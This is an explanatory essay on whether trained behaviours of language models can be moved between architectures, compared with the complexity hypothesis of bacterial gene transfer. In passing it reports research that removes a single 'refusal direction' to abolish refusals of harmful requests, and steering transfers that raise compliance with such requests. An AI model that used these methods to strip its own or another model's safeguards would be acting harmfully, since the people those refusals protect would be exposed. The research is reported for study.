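# Which behaviours of AI models can be moved between architectures

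## What it means to move a behaviour from one model to another

Behaviour transfer is the attempt to reproduce one trained AI model's behaviour in another by moving part of the first model's internals. That part may be a run of layers, a single vector or a set of changes to the model's weights. The practical motive is to save work. Developers often replace their models, and *Cross-LoRA* (2025), a method for moving small trained add-ons between language models, exists because an add-on trained on one model does not work on another without retraining. The other motive is scientific, because if a piece of one network works inside another, the two networks probably compute in similar ways.

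A behaviour is any regular way a model responds, such as refusing a request, answering in French or solving an equation. A capability is a behaviour that requires knowledge or skill, and researchers measure it by success on tasks. The source model is the one a behaviour comes from, and the target model is the one it goes into.

Some behaviours may move more easily than others. In bacteria, genes whose products interact with many other proteins pass between species less often. Similarly, a behaviour that depends on few other parts of the network might survive the move better than one that depends on many.

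A chat model might refuse to tell a user how to build a bomb. Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that a single direction in a model's internal state largely controls such refusals. Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, repeated the experiment on LLaDA-8B, a model that fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Removing one direction cut its refusal rate on 100 harmful requests from 97% to zero, with refusals identified by stock phrases such as "I cannot".

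It is hard to see how one vector could carry the ability to solve word problems, because solving one takes several different steps. Suppose a baker fills 12 trays with 8 rolls each and sells three quarters of the rolls at 50 cents each. To find the takings, a model has to parse the story, work out that there are 96 rolls, hold that number, calculate that 72 were sold, and multiply by the price to get 36 dollars. An error at any step makes the answer wrong.

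Refusal may move more easily than a skill such as arithmetic for two reasons. It seems to depend on fewer parts of the model, and almost any chat model can already refuse, so the transfer only has to activate mechanisms the target has. A target that is bad at arithmetic would need those mechanisms added. An experiment that moves refusal into a model that already refuses cannot show which reason explains the result. The first reason is also weaker than it looks, because the refusal direction may be only the last step in the process. The model must first work out that a request is harmful, which could draw on much of the network. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, accept later findings that refusal occupies several dimensions and treat the single direction as the dominant one.

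### Inside a language model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. A series of layers transforms these lists, and a final step converts the result into a probability for every possible next token. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, write a network as a chain of functions, one per layer:

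f = f⁽ᴸ⁾ ∘ … ∘ f⁽²⁾ ∘ f⁽¹⁾

A model's weights are the numbers inside its layers. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same whatever text comes in. Activations are the list of numbers a layer computes for one token of a text, so they change with the input. The length of that list is the model's width, which is 512 in Pythia-70m, a small research model, and 8,192 in Llama-3-70B.

Each layer in a modern language model adds its output to the list of numbers it receives. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum of the token's initial list and every layer's output so far the residual stream. Each layer takes its input from the stream through one matrix of weights and adds its result back through another. Anything added to the stream therefore reaches all later layers, which makes steering possible. A steering direction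 is a vector that someone adds to the activations to make a behaviour more likely, or removes to make it less likely.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a narrower set of examples, say medical questions or polite refusals. What it leaves behind is a change in the weights, and researchers call that change a task vector:

τ = θ(after fine-tuning) − θ(before fine-tuning)

A LoRA adapter is the economical version. The original weights stay frozen, and training produces only a small low-rank update to add to them.

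### Attention against a recurrent state

Most language models are transformers, and the part that defines a transformer is attention, the step that moves information from one token to another. *Kalman Delta Networks* (2026) gives the formula next to that of the main rival design. In slightly shortened form, the output of attention at position t is a weighted average over all tokens so far:

oₜ = Σᵢ aₜᵢ vᵢ

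Here vᵢ is a vector computed from token i, and the weight aₜᵢ depends on how well a "query" from the current token matches a "key" from token i. The model stores every past key and vector, so it can look up an exact word from thousands of tokens ago, but its memory use grows with the length of the text.

A state-space model such as Mamba keeps no such record. It carries a state h of fixed size and updates it at each token, as Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, set out for the earlier Mamba-2:

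hₜ = αₜ hₜ₋₁ + γₜ Bₜ xₜ,  yₜ = Cₜᵀ hₜ

The number αₜ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old state is kept. The term γₜBₜxₜ adds the new token to the state, and Cₜ determines the output. Everything the model retains about the text so far has to fit into h.

A change to a transformer's query and key weights has no obvious counterpart in a Mamba layer, which has no queries or keys of that kind. Both designs do have a residual stream, so a vector added to the stream in one model at least has a corresponding place in the other. In Falcon-Mamba-7B, the state-space model that Bosco and Srinivasan studied most closely, each layer adds its output to a running sum, as in a transformer.

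Second, the architecture can limit what a model can learn at all. Lahoti and colleagues found that Mamba-2 did no better than random guessing on synthetic arithmetic tasks that require a model to keep track of a changing state, while Mamba-3, which updates its state by a richer rule, solved them almost perfectly. If a mathematical skill does not transfer to a new architecture, that architecture may be unable to compute it. Several recent large models also mix attention layers with recurrent ones, which makes the distinction between architectures less clear.

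### Why a plain copy fails

The simplest transfer would be to take a vector or a weight update from the source model and add it unchanged to the target. Often this is impossible because the dimensions don't match. A direction from Llama-3-70B has 8,192 numbers, while one in Llama-3.2-1B has 2,048.

Padding a task vector with zeros to fit a wider model does not help. *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues, 2026) tested this with task vectors from an image model, measuring the wider model's average accuracy on eight image-recognition tasks. The padded update changed accuracy by −0.26 percentage points, and an update of random numbers changed it by +0.24. Fine-tuning the wider model directly raised accuracy by 31.63 points.

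Equal size does not guarantee a successful transfer either. When Rinaldi and colleagues copied task vectors between two image models of identical shape but different training data, they gained 0.28 points out of a possible 32.01. *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (Son, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy fell from 62.19% to 54.24% in nearly the same test, compared with 92.88% for direct fine-tuning. The results probably differ because Rinaldi and colleagues searched for the best strength at which to add each update, and such a search can shrink a harmful update until it has almost no effect. Son and colleagues report adding theirs without tuning the strength.

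The deeper problem is that the same position in the list means different things in different models. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that the residual stream has no privileged set of axes. Suppose someone rotates every activation x into Rx, where R is a rotation matrix, and changes each layer's input matrix from W to WRᵀ. The layer then computes WRᵀRx, which equals Wx, as before. If they also rotate the output matrices to match, the new model gives the same answers as the old one, but a direction v in the old model becomes Rv in the new one. For a random rotation in 512 dimensions, v and Rv are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine typically about 0.04 in magnitude. Nothing in training pushes separate runs towards the same axes.

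McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, tested whether this happens in practice, using nine copies of Pythia-70m that differ only in their random training seed. The best-fitting rotation between two copies was at a distance of 31.99 from no rotation, compared with 32.00 for a random rotation. McCann then copied steering vectors for sentiment, names and the size of numbers from one copy to the others, where they shifted the output 1.8 to 10 times as much as in the copy they came from. This measures how far the output moved, not whether it moved in the intended way, but a vector pointing in an arbitrary direction would be expected to disturb the model like this.

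Removing a direction taken from another model is a mild intervention. Shnaidman and colleagues took the direction they had used to abolish refusals in LLaDA-8B and removed it, unchanged, from the activations of Llama-3-8B. Refusals did not measurably change, which they interpreted as evidence that the two models represent safety differently. The experiment cannot establish this, because the result would be the same if the two representations were identical apart from a rotation. The LLaDA-8B direction would then be arbitrary in Llama-3-8B, and removing one arbitrary direction out of thousands has almost no effect.

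It is less clear whether rotation alone can map one model's activations onto another's. Son and colleagues' results for two image models of equal width fit the rotation account. The models arranged the same inputs in very similar patterns, but their individual raw activations barely matched until a rotation aligned them. *Thinking in Different Spaces* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, 2026) compared language models from different developers and tested a map limited to rotation against one that could also stretch and shift the space. The rotation map predicted the target's activations worse than the flexible map did even when the flexible map was fitted on shuffled data. The flexible map did much better when fitted on unshuffled data. Because stretching and shifting were added together, it is hard to say how much each contributed. McCann's models are also tiny by current standards.

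Son and colleagues show that, under plain gradient descent, a layer's task vector, the update to its weights, is a sum of products. Each product pairs the activations that entered the layer at one training step with the gradient at its output, which measures how the error would respond to small changes there. The update is therefore expressed in the source model's coordinates on both the input and output sides, and a useful translation has to correct both. Correcting only the input side left accuracy at about 61%, slightly below that of the unmodified target model.

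### How far apart two models are

All of this gets harder as the two models become less alike. Their differences fall roughly into four levels, each greater than the last.

| Step | Source and target | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checkpoints of one model | Pythia-70m early and late in its training |
| 2 | Sizes within one family | Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B |
| 3 | Different families | Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-3B |
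| 4 | Different architectures | Llama-3.1-8B and Falcon-Mamba-7B |

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights, and a fine-tuned model counts here as a later checkpoint of its base. Models trained from different seeds on the same data, like McCann's, are grouped with different sizes in one family because they share a training recipe but no weights. Even checkpoints from the same run can drift apart, as McCann found between step 3,000 and step 143,000 of one Pythia run, where the rotation was about half as large as the one between separate seeds.

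The ladder ranks its steps without measuring the distance between them, but transfer can work much better within a model family than between families. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) reports an experiment that transferred refusal steering from Llama-3.2-1B to other models and measured how often they then complied with harmful requests. With the paper's own method, the rate was 89.1% in Llama-3.2-3B and 28.6% in Qwen2.5-3B. The best competing method reached 38.7% in the Qwen model. Part of the advantage within the Llama family may come from shared training, since Llama-3.2-1B was trained partly on the outputs of larger Llama models, as Armstrong and colleagues note.

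The phrase "cross-architecture" can mislead, because papers often use it for moves between transformers. Armstrong and colleagues use it in their title to cover Llama, Mistral, Gemma, Granite, Qwen and Phi, all of them transformers. The "different architectures" of Rinaldi and colleagues are transformers that vary in width, depth or training data. *Cross-LoRA* calls its method architecture-agnostic based on moves between Qwen, Llama and Gemma. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) uses "cross-architecture" for Llama, Mistral and Qwen, and covers Mamba and another recurrent model, RWKV, under a separate heading for non-transformers. On the ladder above, nearly all of these are moves between sizes or between families. Bosco and Srinivasan, however, moved refusal from transformers into Falcon-Mamba, RWKV-6 and the hybrid Zamba2.

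### Three routes

Researchers have tried three ways of moving a behaviour from one model to another. All three usually need an alignment map, which is a function fitted to turn one model's activations into another's.

- Joining layers, or model stitching, runs a text through the early layers of the source and the late layers of the target, with the map in between.
- Carrying a direction means finding a steering direction in the source, translating it with the map and applying it in the target.
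- Carrying a weight update does the same with a LoRA adapter or a task vector, which then becomes part of the target's weights.

The routes overlap in practice. For example, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fitted a map by joining models of different sizes, then used it to transfer directions that change the language of a reply from one model to another (*Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*).

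Distillation instead retrains the target on the source's outputs. It often works well, but the target relearns the task from examples and receives none of the source's internals. Success therefore shows that the target can learn the behaviour, but not whether the behaviour was portable. The two approaches can have similar names. *GRAFT* (2026) contrasts Trans-LoRA, which trains a fresh adapter on synthetic examples with the source as teacher, with LoRA-X, which projects the existing adapter into the new model. Only LoRA-X moves anything in the sense meant here. GRAFT's own method falls between them, because it moves an adapter and then continues training it on the target.

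The boundary is not entirely clear even for the three routes, because someone has to fit the alignment map on data from the target. Bosco and Srinivasan warn that a flexible enough map could build the target's own refusal direction from scratch, and the experimenter would mistake this for a transfer. They therefore repeated their test with a Procrustes map, which can only rotate and reflect the space.

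## How the number of interactions limits gene transfer between bacteria

The idea that a well-connected part is hard to move comes from the study of bacteria, which often acquire genes from other species. Biologists call this horizontal gene transfer, the movement of genetic material between organisms other than from parent to offspring. Rocha, in *From Trading Genes to Crafting New Tricks*, describes it as particularly frequent in microbes and links it to abilities such as surviving extreme conditions and resisting antimicrobial drugs. Burch, Romanchuk and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Evidence That Complexity Limits Horizontal Gene Transfer*, put its contribution at 10–20% of the protein-coding genes in most bacterial genomes.

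A bacterium can take up loose DNA from its surroundings, receive it from a virus, or get it by conjugation, in which one cell passes DNA directly to another. Conjugation often transfers plasmids, pieces of DNA that replicate separately from the chromosome.

A gene that enters a cell may not last there. If it slows its host's growth, it will usually disappear because cells without it leave more descendants, while a helpful gene can spread through the population. For example, *Staphylococcus aureus* acquired resistance to the antibiotic vancomycin by horizontal transfer. Experiments on transferability therefore tend to measure how well the host grows with the new gene. This is not quite the same as measuring how well the gene works there, which matters for some of the results below.

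### From a gene's function to its connectivity

*Horizontal gene transfer among genomes* (Jain, Rivera and Lake, 1999) compared the genomes of prokaryotes (bacteria and archaea) and divided their genes into two classes. Operational genes do the cell's housekeeping, such as metabolism. Informational genes handle transcription, translation and related processes, which turn the information in DNA into proteins. Operational genes had moved extensively between species, while informational genes rarely had.

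Their explanation was the complexity hypothesis. An informational protein usually works as part of a large assembly. The ribosome, which builds a cell's proteins, contains more than 50 proteins, and a foreign ribosomal protein has to fit others that evolved alongside a different version of it. An enzyme that breaks down a sugar may only need to interact with the sugar.

A similar pattern appears in at least one microbe with a more complex cell. *Dimensions of Horizontal Gene Transfer in Eukaryotic Microbial Pathogens* (Gluck-Thaler and Slot, 2015) reports that the human parasite *Trichomonas vaginalis* acquired 152 genes horizontally, of which 2% were informational and 65% encoded metabolic enzymes. These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how common each class was in the donors, since a class with few genes would supply few transfers even if its genes transferred as easily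 as others.

Informational and operational genes differ in both function and number of partners, so comparing the two classes cannot show which difference matters. Jain and colleagues had already written that the success of a transfer should depend on "the number of interactions that a protein must make with its neighbors". Wellner, Lurie and Gophna (2007), in *Complexity, connectivity, and duplicability as barriers to lateral gene transfer*, proposed widening the hypothesis to cover the total number of a protein's interactions, whether or not they occur inside a stable complex. They called this total connectivity, and it varies widely between genes. In one map of interactions in *Escherichia coli*, the most connected gene has 175 partners and 785 genes have only one, according to Hao, Dewar and colleagues (2022), in *Gene transferability and sociality do not correlate with gene connectivity*.

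Wellner and colleagues found that belonging to a protein complex was not in itself much of a barrier to gene transfer. Proteins that work alone and proteins that work in complexes showed similar signs of past transfer. One possible reason is that bacteria often keep the genes for a complex next to each other on the chromosome, so a single transfer can move the whole set. For example, the genes for the type III secretion system, a large syringe-like complex that some bacteria use to inject proteins into host cells, have moved between species many times. A gene whose protein has many partners may be hard to transfer alone but much easier to transfer along with the genes for those partners.

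The results for number of interactions were mixed. Among well-characterised *E. coli* proteins, those with several interactions showed fewer signs of transfer than those with one. In a larger dataset from a high-throughput experiment, the difference was not significant, and the scores differed slightly in the opposite direction. Genes with an unusual DNA composition, which probably arrived recently, had 3.99 interaction partners on average, compared with 4.31 for *E. coli* genes in general, a barely significant difference (p = 0.049).

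In 2011 Cohen, Gophna and Pupko made the stronger claim that a protein's connectivity, not its function, is the barrier to transfer. If they are right, a metabolic protein with many partners should transfer about as badly as a ribosomal protein with just as many. Davids and Zhang (2008), in *The impact of horizontal gene transfer in shaping operons*, also found that the conserved core genes of *E. coli* have more interactions than the genes it acquired horizontally.

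All of these studies infer past transfers from present-day genomes, which has drawbacks. Hao and colleagues point out that such studies often estimate transfer from patterns of gene gain and loss, which duplication or deletion can also produce. Transfers between nearly identical bacteria leave little trace in the sequence, and a transfer leaves none if the host didn't keep the gene.

### Wrong partners or wrong amounts

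Highly connected genes might also transfer badly because they change dosage, the amount of a protein that a cell makes. Papp, Pál and Hurst developed this idea, called the balance hypothesis, from work on yeast in 2003. Suppose a complex contains one molecule each of proteins A and B. If a cell acquires a second gene for A and makes twice as much A, half of the A molecules have no B to bind to. The surplus can interfere with assembly or stick to other proteins. This would happen even if the new gene were an exact copy of the old one.

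Under the complexity hypothesis, an exact copy should cause no such trouble, because it would fit the host's proteins perfectly. Problems arise when the donor's version has diverged from the host's. The two versions are orthologs, genes in different species that descend from the same ancestral gene. Biologists usually measure their divergence as the percentage of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, that differ between them. Wellner and colleagues describe an especially harmful case, in which the foreign protein is similar enough to bind to a complex of the host's proteins but different enough to destabilise it.

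Both hypotheses therefore predict that connectivity lowers transfer on average, but they differ over the role of divergence. To see why, suppose each of a protein's interactions survives the move independently, with a probability of 0.99 for a slightly diverged copy and 0.95 for a more diverged one. A protein with one partner then keeps all its interactions 99% of the time in the first case and 95% in the second, a drop of 4 percentage points. For a protein with 50 partners, the figures are 61% and 8%, a drop of 53 points.

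Statisticians call this an interaction between two variables, which has nothing to do with interactions between proteins. If T is transferability, C is connectivity and D is divergence, a simple version is:

T = a − bC − dD − eCD

The balance hypothesis implies that b is positive and e is zero, because extra protein does the same damage however similar it is to the host's own. The complexity hypothesis implies that e is positive, because each percentage point of divergence does more harm in a highly connected gene. To tell the hypotheses apart, researchers need many genes with different numbers of partners, and many versions of each gene from closely and distantly related donors.

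### Seventy-four genomes in *E. coli*

Burch and colleagues found such a dataset in early genome sequencing, which had transferred a huge number of genes into *E. coli* as a by-product. Laboratories using the shotgun method broke a genome into random fragments, inserted each one into a plasmid and put the plasmids into *E. coli*. They then sequenced the fragments from the cells that grew, so a gene that harmed *E. coli* would tend to be missing or rare in the results.

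Sorek and colleagues had already used these libraries to look for genes that were completely absent. They confirmed that *E. coli* expressed most of the foreign genes, meaning it made their products, and that expression was a critical factor in why some genes were absent. Genes missing from the libraries also tended to fail on plasmids present in only one copy per cell, so the large number of copies in the original method was not the only cause.

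Burch and colleagues took libraries from 70 bacteria and 4 archaea and counted how many plasmids contained each gene in full, rather than looking for absent genes. They call this count coverage. To use coverage as a measure of transferability, they first had to remove two distortions that arose before any DNA entered *E. coli*.

Long genes are less likely than short ones to fit inside a random fragment. A fragment of x bases can contain a whole gene of l bases in x + 1 − l positions. A 3,000-base fragment can therefore contain a 1,000-base gene in 2,001 positions but a 2,500-base gene in only 501, a fourfold difference with no biological cause. Burch and colleagues calculated this bias from the actual fragment lengths in each library and divided it out. In the median library, gene length could explain 9.2% of the variance in coverage before this correction and 0.2% after it.

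The other distortion comes from a gene's position. Bacteria copy their chromosome from a fixed starting point, so a rapidly dividing cell contains extra copies of the genes near it. In some libraries those genes were overrepresented, probably because the laboratory had collected the donor cells while they were growing fast. Burch and colleagues fitted a sine curve to coverage along each chromosome and divided by that as well. The resulting relative coverage is:

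relative coverage = observed count ÷ (length bias × value expected at that position)

They then searched the 74 genomes for orthologs of each *E. coli* gene and kept the 1,295 genes that had at least 16 orthologs with a wide enough spread of divergence. They gave each gene two scores: the average relative coverage of its orthologs, and the slope of a line showing how coverage changed as the orthologs became more different from the *E. coli* version. They measured connectivity by counting each gene's experimentally supported interactions in STRING, a public database of protein interactions.

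Average coverage fell as connectivity rose, and the slope against divergence became more negative. For both results in the table, Burch and colleagues controlled for how strongly *E. coli* expresses its own copy of each gene and for the gene's functional category.

| Genes | Number | Change in average coverage per partner | P | Change in slope per partner | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,295 | −0.00065 | 0.0000002 | −0.000033 | 0.0027 |
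| Translation | 192 | −0.00083 | 0.000014 | −0.000040 | 0.0009 |
| Other functions | 1,102 | −0.00098 | 0.0012 | −0.000056 | 0.046 |

Relative coverage is about 1 for a typical gene, so 100 additional interaction partners would lower it by roughly 0.065, or 6 to 7%. Coverage also falls more steeply with sequence divergence when a gene has more partners. Moving from an ortholog that differs in 10% of its amino acids to one that differs in 40% would lower coverage by about 0.1 more for a gene with 100 additional partners than for a less connected gene.

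The slope result supports the complexity hypothesis over the balance hypothesis, which gives no reason for divergence to matter more in highly connected genes. It does not rule out dosage effects, since both mechanisms could operate together. The separate results for translation genes and other genes also suggest that function alone does not explain why informational genes transfer badly. If it did, connectivity should make no difference within each group, but it made a difference of similar size in both. The evidence for the slope effect outside translation is weak, however, with a P value only just under 0.05.

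Connectivity predicts very little about any individual gene, however. It explained 16% of the variance in average coverage without the controls, but only 2% with them. The figures differ because highly connected genes also tend to be strongly expressed and to belong to certain functional categories. The 16% may therefore include effects of expression or function, while the 2% leaves out any effect that connectivity shares with them. Burch and colleagues consider the 2% an underestimate, partly because the database contains many poorly studied proteins with unrecorded partners. Among translation proteins, which biologists understand better, connectivity explained 9% of the variance after the controls. The effect on slopes is smaller, as its test statistic implies that connectivity explains about 0.7% of their variance across all the genes.

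The number of interactions leaves much of the variation in transferability unexplained, even among the most connected proteins. Among genes whose proteins have more than 80 partners, Burch and colleagues compared the ten most transferable with the ten least transferable. Both lists consist of ribosomal proteins and parts of RNA polymerase, the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA. Ribosomal proteins S4 and S8 transferred well and S7 and S10 badly, and they found no difference in function, length or structure that would explain this.

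Coverage also measures only whether *E. coli* tolerates a gene. The host still has its own working copy, so the foreign protein does not have to do anything useful, and a gene that *E. coli* failed to express would look highly transferable. Wellner and colleagues had noted that genes from very distant donors may do less harm because the host expresses them poorly. This should make distant genes look more transferable in the libraries, so it is unlikely to have produced the decline with divergence that Burch and colleagues found.

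The study also covers only genes that have a counterpart in *E. coli*, because its hypotheses are about how a foreign protein might disturb a native protein's partners or add to that protein's dosage. Many of the best-known transfers, including those of antibiotic resistance, bring in a gene with no native version to compete with, but such a gene may lack the partners it needs to work. Burch and colleagues leave open whether connectivity limits these transfers. The equivalent in a model would be adding a skill that the target lacks.

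### Experiments with 44 genes

An earlier, more controlled experiment found that the number of interactions had no effect. In *Experimental determination of evolutionary barriers to horizontal gene transfer*, Acar Kirit, Lagator and Bollback (2020) moved 44 genes from *Salmonella* Typhimurium into *E. coli*, choosing genes that ranged from 1 to 40 protein interactions. They put every gene under the same genetic switch so that differences in regulation could not affect the results. Then they grew cells carrying each gene together with cells carrying an empty plasmid and tracked which became more common. With 32 repeats per gene, they could detect growth differences of about half a percent.

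Thirty-six genes slowed growth, 5 had no measurable effect and 3 sped it up, with a median reduction of about 2% per generation. The number of interactions did not predict how much a gene slowed growth (p = 0.245), and neither did whether the gene was informational or operational. Longer genes slowed growth more, as did genes whose proteins had more disordered regions, which are stretches without a fixed shape.

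They also tested dosage directly by giving *E. coli* extra copies of its own versions of the same genes. Because these copies were identical to the resident genes, any harm had to come from the additional protein. For 18 of the 36 harmful genes, the extra native copy was at least as harmful as the *Salmonella* one. Dosage alone could therefore explain the harm in half the cases, without a poor fit between foreign and native proteins.

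Burch and colleagues suggest that Acar Kirit and colleagues found no connectivity effect because their experiment was too small, which is plausible if the true effect is small. If connectivity explains 2% of the variance, a study of 44 genes has only about a 15% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% threshold. If it explains 16%, the chance is nearly 80%. The comparison is rough because Acar Kirit and colleagues measured each gene far more precisely, and less noise would make a real effect easier to detect. Still, their null result is much better evidence against a large effect than against a small one.

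*Salmonella* and *E. coli* are close relatives, and Acar Kirit and colleagues expected most of the transferred proteins to keep their normal interactions. If they do, the complexity hypothesis predicts that connectivity has little effect. The experiment also used only one donor, so it could not test whether divergence does more harm to highly connected genes than to less connected ones.

The result is harder to reconcile with the balance hypothesis, which predicts that transferring highly connected genes harms the host even when donor and host are nearly identical. Dosage clearly mattered, but the damage did not rise with the number of interaction partners. This may be partly because the transferred genes were among the most active 0.5% of all genes in the cell, and such large amounts of protein could cause harm in ways that have little to do with specific partners.

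Later experiments with the same set of genes point to other influences on transfer. In *Evolutionary barriers to horizontal gene transfer in macrophage-associated Salmonella*, Bhatia, Acar Kirit and colleagues (2023) moved the *E. coli* versions into *Salmonella* and grew the cells in four environments that resemble conditions during an infection. Most genes were again harmful, and the barriers they identified were dosage, gene length and the environment. In *The Role of the Environment in Horizontal Gene Transfer*, Acar Kirit, Bollback and Lagator (2022) tested the original transfers in six environments and found that a gene's effect depended heavily on which one the bacteria grew in. How easily a gene can be transferred thus depends partly on the environment, which may be one reason why connectivity alone predicts it so poorly.

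### Genes on plasmids

Plasmids move between cells much more often than chromosomes do, so under the complexity hypothesis plasmid genes should have fewer interaction partners than chromosomal genes. Hao and colleagues compared the two in 134 bacterial species and found that this was true in 132. On average, chromosomal genes had about 2.6 times as many partners.

The hypothesis also implies that the most mobile plasmids carry the least connected genes. Conjugative plasmids carry everything they need to move to another cell, mobilizable plasmids need help from a conjugative plasmid in the same cell, and non-mobilizable plasmids cannot move by conjugation. Yet genes on conjugative and mobilizable plasmids had almost the same number of interaction partners, about 17 fewer than chromosomal genes. Genes on non-mobilizable plasmids had about 14 fewer than chromosomal genes.

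The difference between 17 and 14 is in the direction the complexity hypothesis predicts, and the comparison between mobilizable and non-mobilizable plasmids was statistically significant (p = 0.028). But Hao and colleagues preferred a simpler model that treated all plasmids alike, because it balanced fit and complexity better, and they concluded that mobility has little influence. A plasmid's host range (how distantly related the bacteria that carry it are) made no clear difference either.

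Their alternative explanation is that plasmids are an unreliable place to keep an important gene. A dividing cell sometimes fails to pass its plasmid to both daughters, and bacteria may lose a plasmid that harms them more than it helps. Losing an essential gene this way would be fatal, and essential genes tend to have many partners. In Wellner and colleagues' data, essential *E. coli* genes averaged 5.8 partners, compared with 4.3 for all genes. Natural selection could therefore keep highly connected genes on the chromosome even if they would work perfectly well in another species. This would also explain why plasmids that cannot move by conjugation still carry genes with few partners.

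This is a serious objection to using the plasmid pattern as evidence for the complexity hypothesis. It is weaker against the results of Burch and colleagues, who measured the effects of moving genes into a new host rather than where bacteria had kept them over evolutionary time. The instability of plasmids also does not explain why divergence was more harmful to highly connected genes. Another weakness of the plasmid comparison is that Hao and colleagues classified mobility from each plasmid's DNA sequence, which indicates whether the plasmid can move but not how often its genes have moved.

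### Whether transfer itself lowers connectivity

Transfer may also affect connectivity, because a gene that stays in one species for a long time can gradually acquire interaction partners there. Wellner and colleagues thought this better explained why recently transferred genes had slightly fewer interactions, though they could not rule out that hosts reject highly connected genes. Gluck-Thaler and Slot describe a survey of metabolic enzymes in several pathogens that found no difference in connectivity between transferred and inherited genes. The survey's researchers suggested that the transferred genes had been in the pathogens long enough to join the network.

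Under the simplicity hypothesis, frequent movement can also keep a gene's connectivity low or even reduce it. If a gene survives mainly by spreading to new hosts, versions that depend less on any particular host will spread more successfully, so frequently moved genes would come to have fewer partners over time.

Jones, Susko and Bielawski (2022), in *Evolution of the connectivity and indispensability of a transferable gene*, built a mathematical model to see whether this could work. They define connectivity somewhat differently, as the degree to which a gene's product requires its current host's cellular environment in order to be useful. A gene with connectivity z establishes itself in a new bacterial population with probability:

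p = e^(−0.2z)

A transfer attempt succeeds about 13.5% of the time at z = 10 and about 16.5% at z = 9, so losing one dependency makes each attempt around 22% more likely to succeed. The model also includes how much the host depends on the gene. That dependence protects the gene from deletion while the gene is not useful, but it falls to zero whenever the gene enters a new population, because the new host does not yet rely on it.

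Jones and colleagues started their simulations with 1,000 populations of the gene and a connectivity of 10. Mutations that added a dependency were 100 times as likely as mutations that removed one, so connectivity would rise without selection. The outcome depended on how often the gene had a chance to enter new populations. At a rate of 0.06 per time step, connectivity rose and only 2 populations remained at the end. At a rate of 0.08, connectivity fell despite the bias in mutation, and the number of populations grew to 8,630.

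These simulations show that the mechanism is possible, but Jones and colleagues say that whether it operates in nature is still an open question. The mechanism would be another reason why mobile genes have few partners, so the low connectivity of genes that have already moved is weak evidence that high connectivity kept the others from moving. This problem affects the shotgun libraries less, because laboratories chose the DNA fragments at random and moved them all at once, which left the genes no time to lose partners.

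## Turning the biological rule into a prediction about models

Testing the complexity hypothesis on neural networks requires counterparts for the three quantities that Burch and colleagues measured in bacteria: connectivity, divergence and transferability. Nobody appears to have published such a test. AI researchers have borrowed vocabulary from genetics, as in the title of *Genes in Intelligent Agents* (2023), but they do not seem to have borrowed the rule about connectivity.

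| In bacteria | In models | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Donor and host | Source and target model | Close |
| Gene | Behaviour, moved as a vector, a run of layers or a weight update | Loose |
| Number of interaction partners | Number of other parts the behaviour depends on or affects | Loose |
| Share of amino acids that differ | Mismatch between the two models' activations | Loose |
| How well the host tolerates the gene | How much of the behaviour appears in the target | Loose |

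A gene carries the instructions for its protein. A LoRA adapter is fairly similar, because it adds new computation to the target. A steering direction adds only a signal, and the target's own layers have to produce the behaviour in response. Steering is more like giving *E. coli* lactose, which makes it switch on genes it already has for digesting lactose.

Transferability in biology corresponds loosely to transferability in models, because the shotgun libraries show only whether *E. coli* tolerates a gene. Experiments on models mostly measure whether the behaviour works in the target, and less often what else the transfer damages. A close copy of the biological test would measure both.

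### Four measures of connectivity

One way to measure connectivity is to count the components a behaviour needs. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) for 20 simple tasks in small models trained on Python code. They disabled components by freezing each one at its average activation, and searched for the smallest set, called a circuit, that could still do the task to a fixed standard. One model needed only 12 nodes (single neurons and channels) and 9 connections to close a string with the right quotation mark.

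The size of the smallest circuit that can produce a behaviour is a better measure of how many components the behaviour needs than the number one must remove to abolish it. The removal count can rank behaviours in the wrong order. Suppose one behaviour needs ten components working in sequence, while either of two components can produce another behaviour alone. Removing any one of the ten abolishes the first behaviour, but abolishing the second requires removing both of its components. The first behaviour therefore has the lower removal count, one against two, even though its smallest working circuit has ten components and the second's has one.

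Real language models have backups. When a researcher removes one component, later components often partly compensate, which *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) calls self-repair or the Hydra effect. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) argues that a component's importance therefore depends on which others remain. Its method removes the main circuit first, then looks for components that have become important.

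Circuit size also depends on the model. Gao and colleagues trained their models with most weights fixed at zero. Ordinary models that predicted text equally well needed circuits about 16 times as large for the same tasks. Researchers can therefore compare the circuit sizes of two behaviours within one model, but they learn little from comparing sizes across models.

The smallest weight update that installs a behaviour is easier to find. A LoRA adapter adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix, and its rank is the number of independent directions the change can use. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (Ward, Riechers and Shai, 2025) reports that rank-1 adapters gave Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct 73–90% of the gain on reasoning tests that retraining all its weights gave. Rank 1 is the lowest possible, so by this measure reasoning would be as narrow as a behaviour can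 be.

That is hard to believe. The adapters were rank 1 in each matrix, but there were 448 of them, spread over every layer. More importantly, the size of an update reflects what the model was missing, and the behaviour may use much more than that. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, raised a Qwen model's accuracy on mathematical word problems from 76% to 91% by training 13 numbers. They suggest that the model may already have had the knowledge and only needed to change its style, for instance by writing longer answers. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) describes starting step-by-step reasoning by changing one internal feature at the first generated token, though the reasoning that follows could still use much of the network.

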